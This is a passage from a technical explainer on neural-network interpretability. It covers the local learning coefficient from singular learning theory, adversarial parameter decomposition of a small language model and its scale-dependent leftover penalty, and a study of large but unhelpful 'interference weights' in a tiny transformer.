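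The construction is also awkward to apply when dependencies are only approximate, as they are in real networks. The paper therefore introduces the Interaction Basis, a more practical way to choose directions in each layer's activations. It handles linear dependence between activations and between the gradients that flow back to a layer, but not neurons that switch on together. Bushnaq and Braun, who co-wrote the paper, have since worked on splitting up the weights themselves instead of finding a better basis for the activations.

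### The local learning coefficient

The same paper also counts how many parameters a network effectively uses, with a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. The local learning coefficient is

λ = the limit of ε · d log V(ε) / dε as ε approaches 0.

V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In the four-weight network, the behavioral loss near the original setting depends only on the two products u1 v1 and u2 v2. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 narrows the allowed range of each product tenfold, so the volume falls 100-fold and λ is 1. The effective parameter count, 2λ, is therefore 2, which is also the rank of the Fisher matrix.

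The coefficient λ and half the rank differ at more degenerate settings. One example is a neuron at u = v = 0 with a standard normal input. Its behavioral loss is u²v²/2, and every entry of its Fisher matrix is zero, so the rank gives an effective parameter count of 0. But the region where the loss is below ε is a narrow cross along the two axes, and its area shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε, so λ is ½ and the effective count is 1.

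Rescaling multiplies small volumes by a constant, and differentiating the logarithm of the volume removes that constant, so λ is invariant. Dinh and colleagues' objection that a flat region can have infinite volume doesn't apply, because λ depends only on how fast the volume shrinks near the minimum. λ still depends on the input distribution, as the Fisher matrix does, because the loss is an average over inputs.

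For interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to stop at a positive ε, so that functions that differ only by noise count as the same. The value of λ then depends on ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, λ is close to ½ when ε is far below 0.0001 and close to ¼ when ε is far above it. They leave the right cutoff as an open problem, but suggest, for example, basing it on the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The coefficient is also one number for a region of parameter space, so it measures how much of a network is redundant but doesn't identify which weights matter.

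### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to answer that second question. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parameter components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. Early versions worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete small language model.

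VPD works in four steps:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a leftover. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the layer's input and writes one direction of its output.
2. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text.
3. Each subcomponent is then multiplied by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be present, absent or anything in between.
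4. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the original outputs and the outputs after these partial deletions. Some deletions are random, and an optimizer chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

Further terms in the training loss keep the importance values low, discourage subcomponents that are important too often, and shrink the leftover.

Deleting a component avoids the difficulty with single weights in attention heads. A component is a direction in parameter space, so a change of basis transforms it along with the weights. Its rank stays the same, and removing it has the same effect on the output. Four of VPD's five loss terms depend only on outputs after deletions and on importance values, so they are also invariant, provided the second network can learn the same importance values from the transformed activations.

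Requiring that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination is much stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. Under the weaker requirement, one could invent a separate component for every text, make it reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare all the others unimportant. Such a lookup table would reveal nothing about the model. VPD's random and adversarial deletions rule this out, because the invented components would interfere with one another whenever several were present.

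In an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 in "The princess lost her crown". With only six subcomponents kept, the probability rises to 0.895, so they seem to explain the prediction. But under the stricter test, where an adversary chooses how much of each other subcomponent to leave in, it falls below 0.0005. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the same test is 0.443. Fisher importance scores one deletion at a time, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

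The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 were important at each position. The table gives the model's loss on held-out text without the leftover. The last column gives the fraction of the original training run the model needed to reach the same loss.

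| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition breaks down when an adversary searches long enough for harmful deletions. The average KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because unused mechanisms each add a little noise to the output. An adversary with enough freedom could line up that noise in one direction, even in a decomposition that is otherwise correct.

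### The leftover

The remaining term in VPD's loss is the average squared difference between each original weight and the matching entry in the sum of the subcomponents. This measures Euclidean distance in the raw weights, so rescaling changes it. The choice of metric matters only when the subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, because a difference of zero has length zero in every metric.

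Suppose the components of the four-weight network account for everything except a tenth of u2 or a tenth of v2.

| Missing part | Squared size at (1, 4) | Squared size at (10, 0.4) | Fisher length at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of u2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 |
| A tenth of v2 | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.08 |

Rescaling does not change how either omission affects the output, but it multiplies the penalty for the first by 100 and divides the penalty for the second by 100.

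In VPD's language model, the leftover ended with an average square of 0.0000024 per weight, or a typical size of about 0.0015. The penalty on it has a coefficient of 10 million, so it contributed 24.0 of the final training loss of 24.62. The penalty was clearly still active at the end of training, though its share of the loss doesn't show how strongly it shaped the subcomponents.

Some of the leftover may be unavoidable. Each query and key matrix is 768 by 768 but has only 512 subcomponents, whose sum has rank at most 512. If the original matrix has full rank, training cannot bring the leftover to zero. The raw penalty then favours dropping the directions with the smallest weights, and which directions those are depends on scale. For example, the first layer of the four-weight network is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. If only one rank-one component is available, the penalty favours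 keeping the 3 and leaving out the second neuron. Rescaling the second neuron by 10 changes the entries to 3 and 10, and the penalty then favours leaving out the first neuron.

This model's exact rescaling symmetries are also in its queries and keys, where rotary position encoding leaves 384 free scales per layer. Its plain GELU neurons have no exact rescaling symmetries. Its value and output matrices allow changes of basis, but each has 1,024 subcomponents, enough to reproduce it exactly.

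Several things limit the damage. VPD sets the leftover's importance to zero by definition and includes it in the random and adversarial deletions, so a leftover that affected the output would raise the output-based losses. Bushnaq and colleagues add the raw penalty only because those losses are imperfect in practice. They advise increasing its coefficient until removing the leftover barely changes the model's output, which tests the leftover's function rather than its size. In their model, removing it raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. The model was also trained with weight decay, which pushes paired matrices towards balance, so its raw scales are probably not extreme. Decomposing a model that an earlier step has rescaled calls for more care, such as balancing the weights first or measuring the leftover by its Fisher length.

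Another option is to measure the leftover by its effect on a layer's output on real data. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions reflects what the model does. Their method learns components that reproduce a weight matrix's output on the model's own activations. This removes part of the dependence on scale. In the four-weight network, omitting a tenth of v2 gives an average squared error of 0.08 before and after rescaling, but omitting a tenth of u2 gives an error that still rises from 0.01 to 1, because the rescaling changes the scale of the first layer's output.

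Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three language models. A language model judge had to pick which of five text examples didn't belong to a given component, so random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with the layer-output objective added | 43% | 25% | 24% |

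On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as random ones. The comparison covers only single matrices, and a method's inventors may tune their own method better than a rival's. It also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because adding the layer-output objective gives VPD a training signal much closer to the matrix as well. The gains from that objective were small, so most of VPD's difficulty probably has other causes.

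### Large weights that do no useful work

VPD gives each subcomponent a separate importance at each position in a text. A more ambitious aim is to read a network like a computer program, from one description that holds in every context. Superposition makes this hard. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions, and a large weight can connect two unrelated features. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines these interference weights, defined as connections that link interpretable parts of a model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

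The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a wider layer of more interpretable features. They multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another.

A weight can be large by an invariant measure and still never improve a prediction. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight has an effect it makes the prediction worse. Its size is not an artefact of scale, because the weight is the product of the input vector for "IN" and the output vector for "utions", and a change of basis in the residual stream leaves that product unchanged.

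To find such weights, the researchers measured effectiveness, which is half the average Fisher length of a weight's contribution to the outputs. For a contribution a to the logit of a token with probability p, half the Fisher length is ½p(1 − p)a². A contribution of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a contribution of 1 to a token with probability 0.1 scores 0.045, over 200 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

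Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every pruning level. Large weights can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights correctly promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

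Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output, but not whether the change is an improvement. The researchers therefore also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the training loss when a weight is removed. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but at moderate effectiveness helpful and harmful weights were mixed. An explanation of what the model has learned to do well can leave out the harmful weights, but an explanation of what the model does has to include them, because removing them changes its outputs and so increases the behavioral loss.

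Both measures are averages over training text, so a description filtered by them doesn't hold in every context. The discarded weight would affect the prediction in a text where "utions" was a plausible next token after "IN". The full set of virtual weights applies to every input, but it is about a hundred times larger than the model it describes.

The description is still long after filtering. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. Keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4 percent of the weights, and keeping 99 percent would require 13.6 percent, or about 45 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers doubt that a better importance measure would do much better, and expect more improvement from finding a better set of features for expressing the weights.
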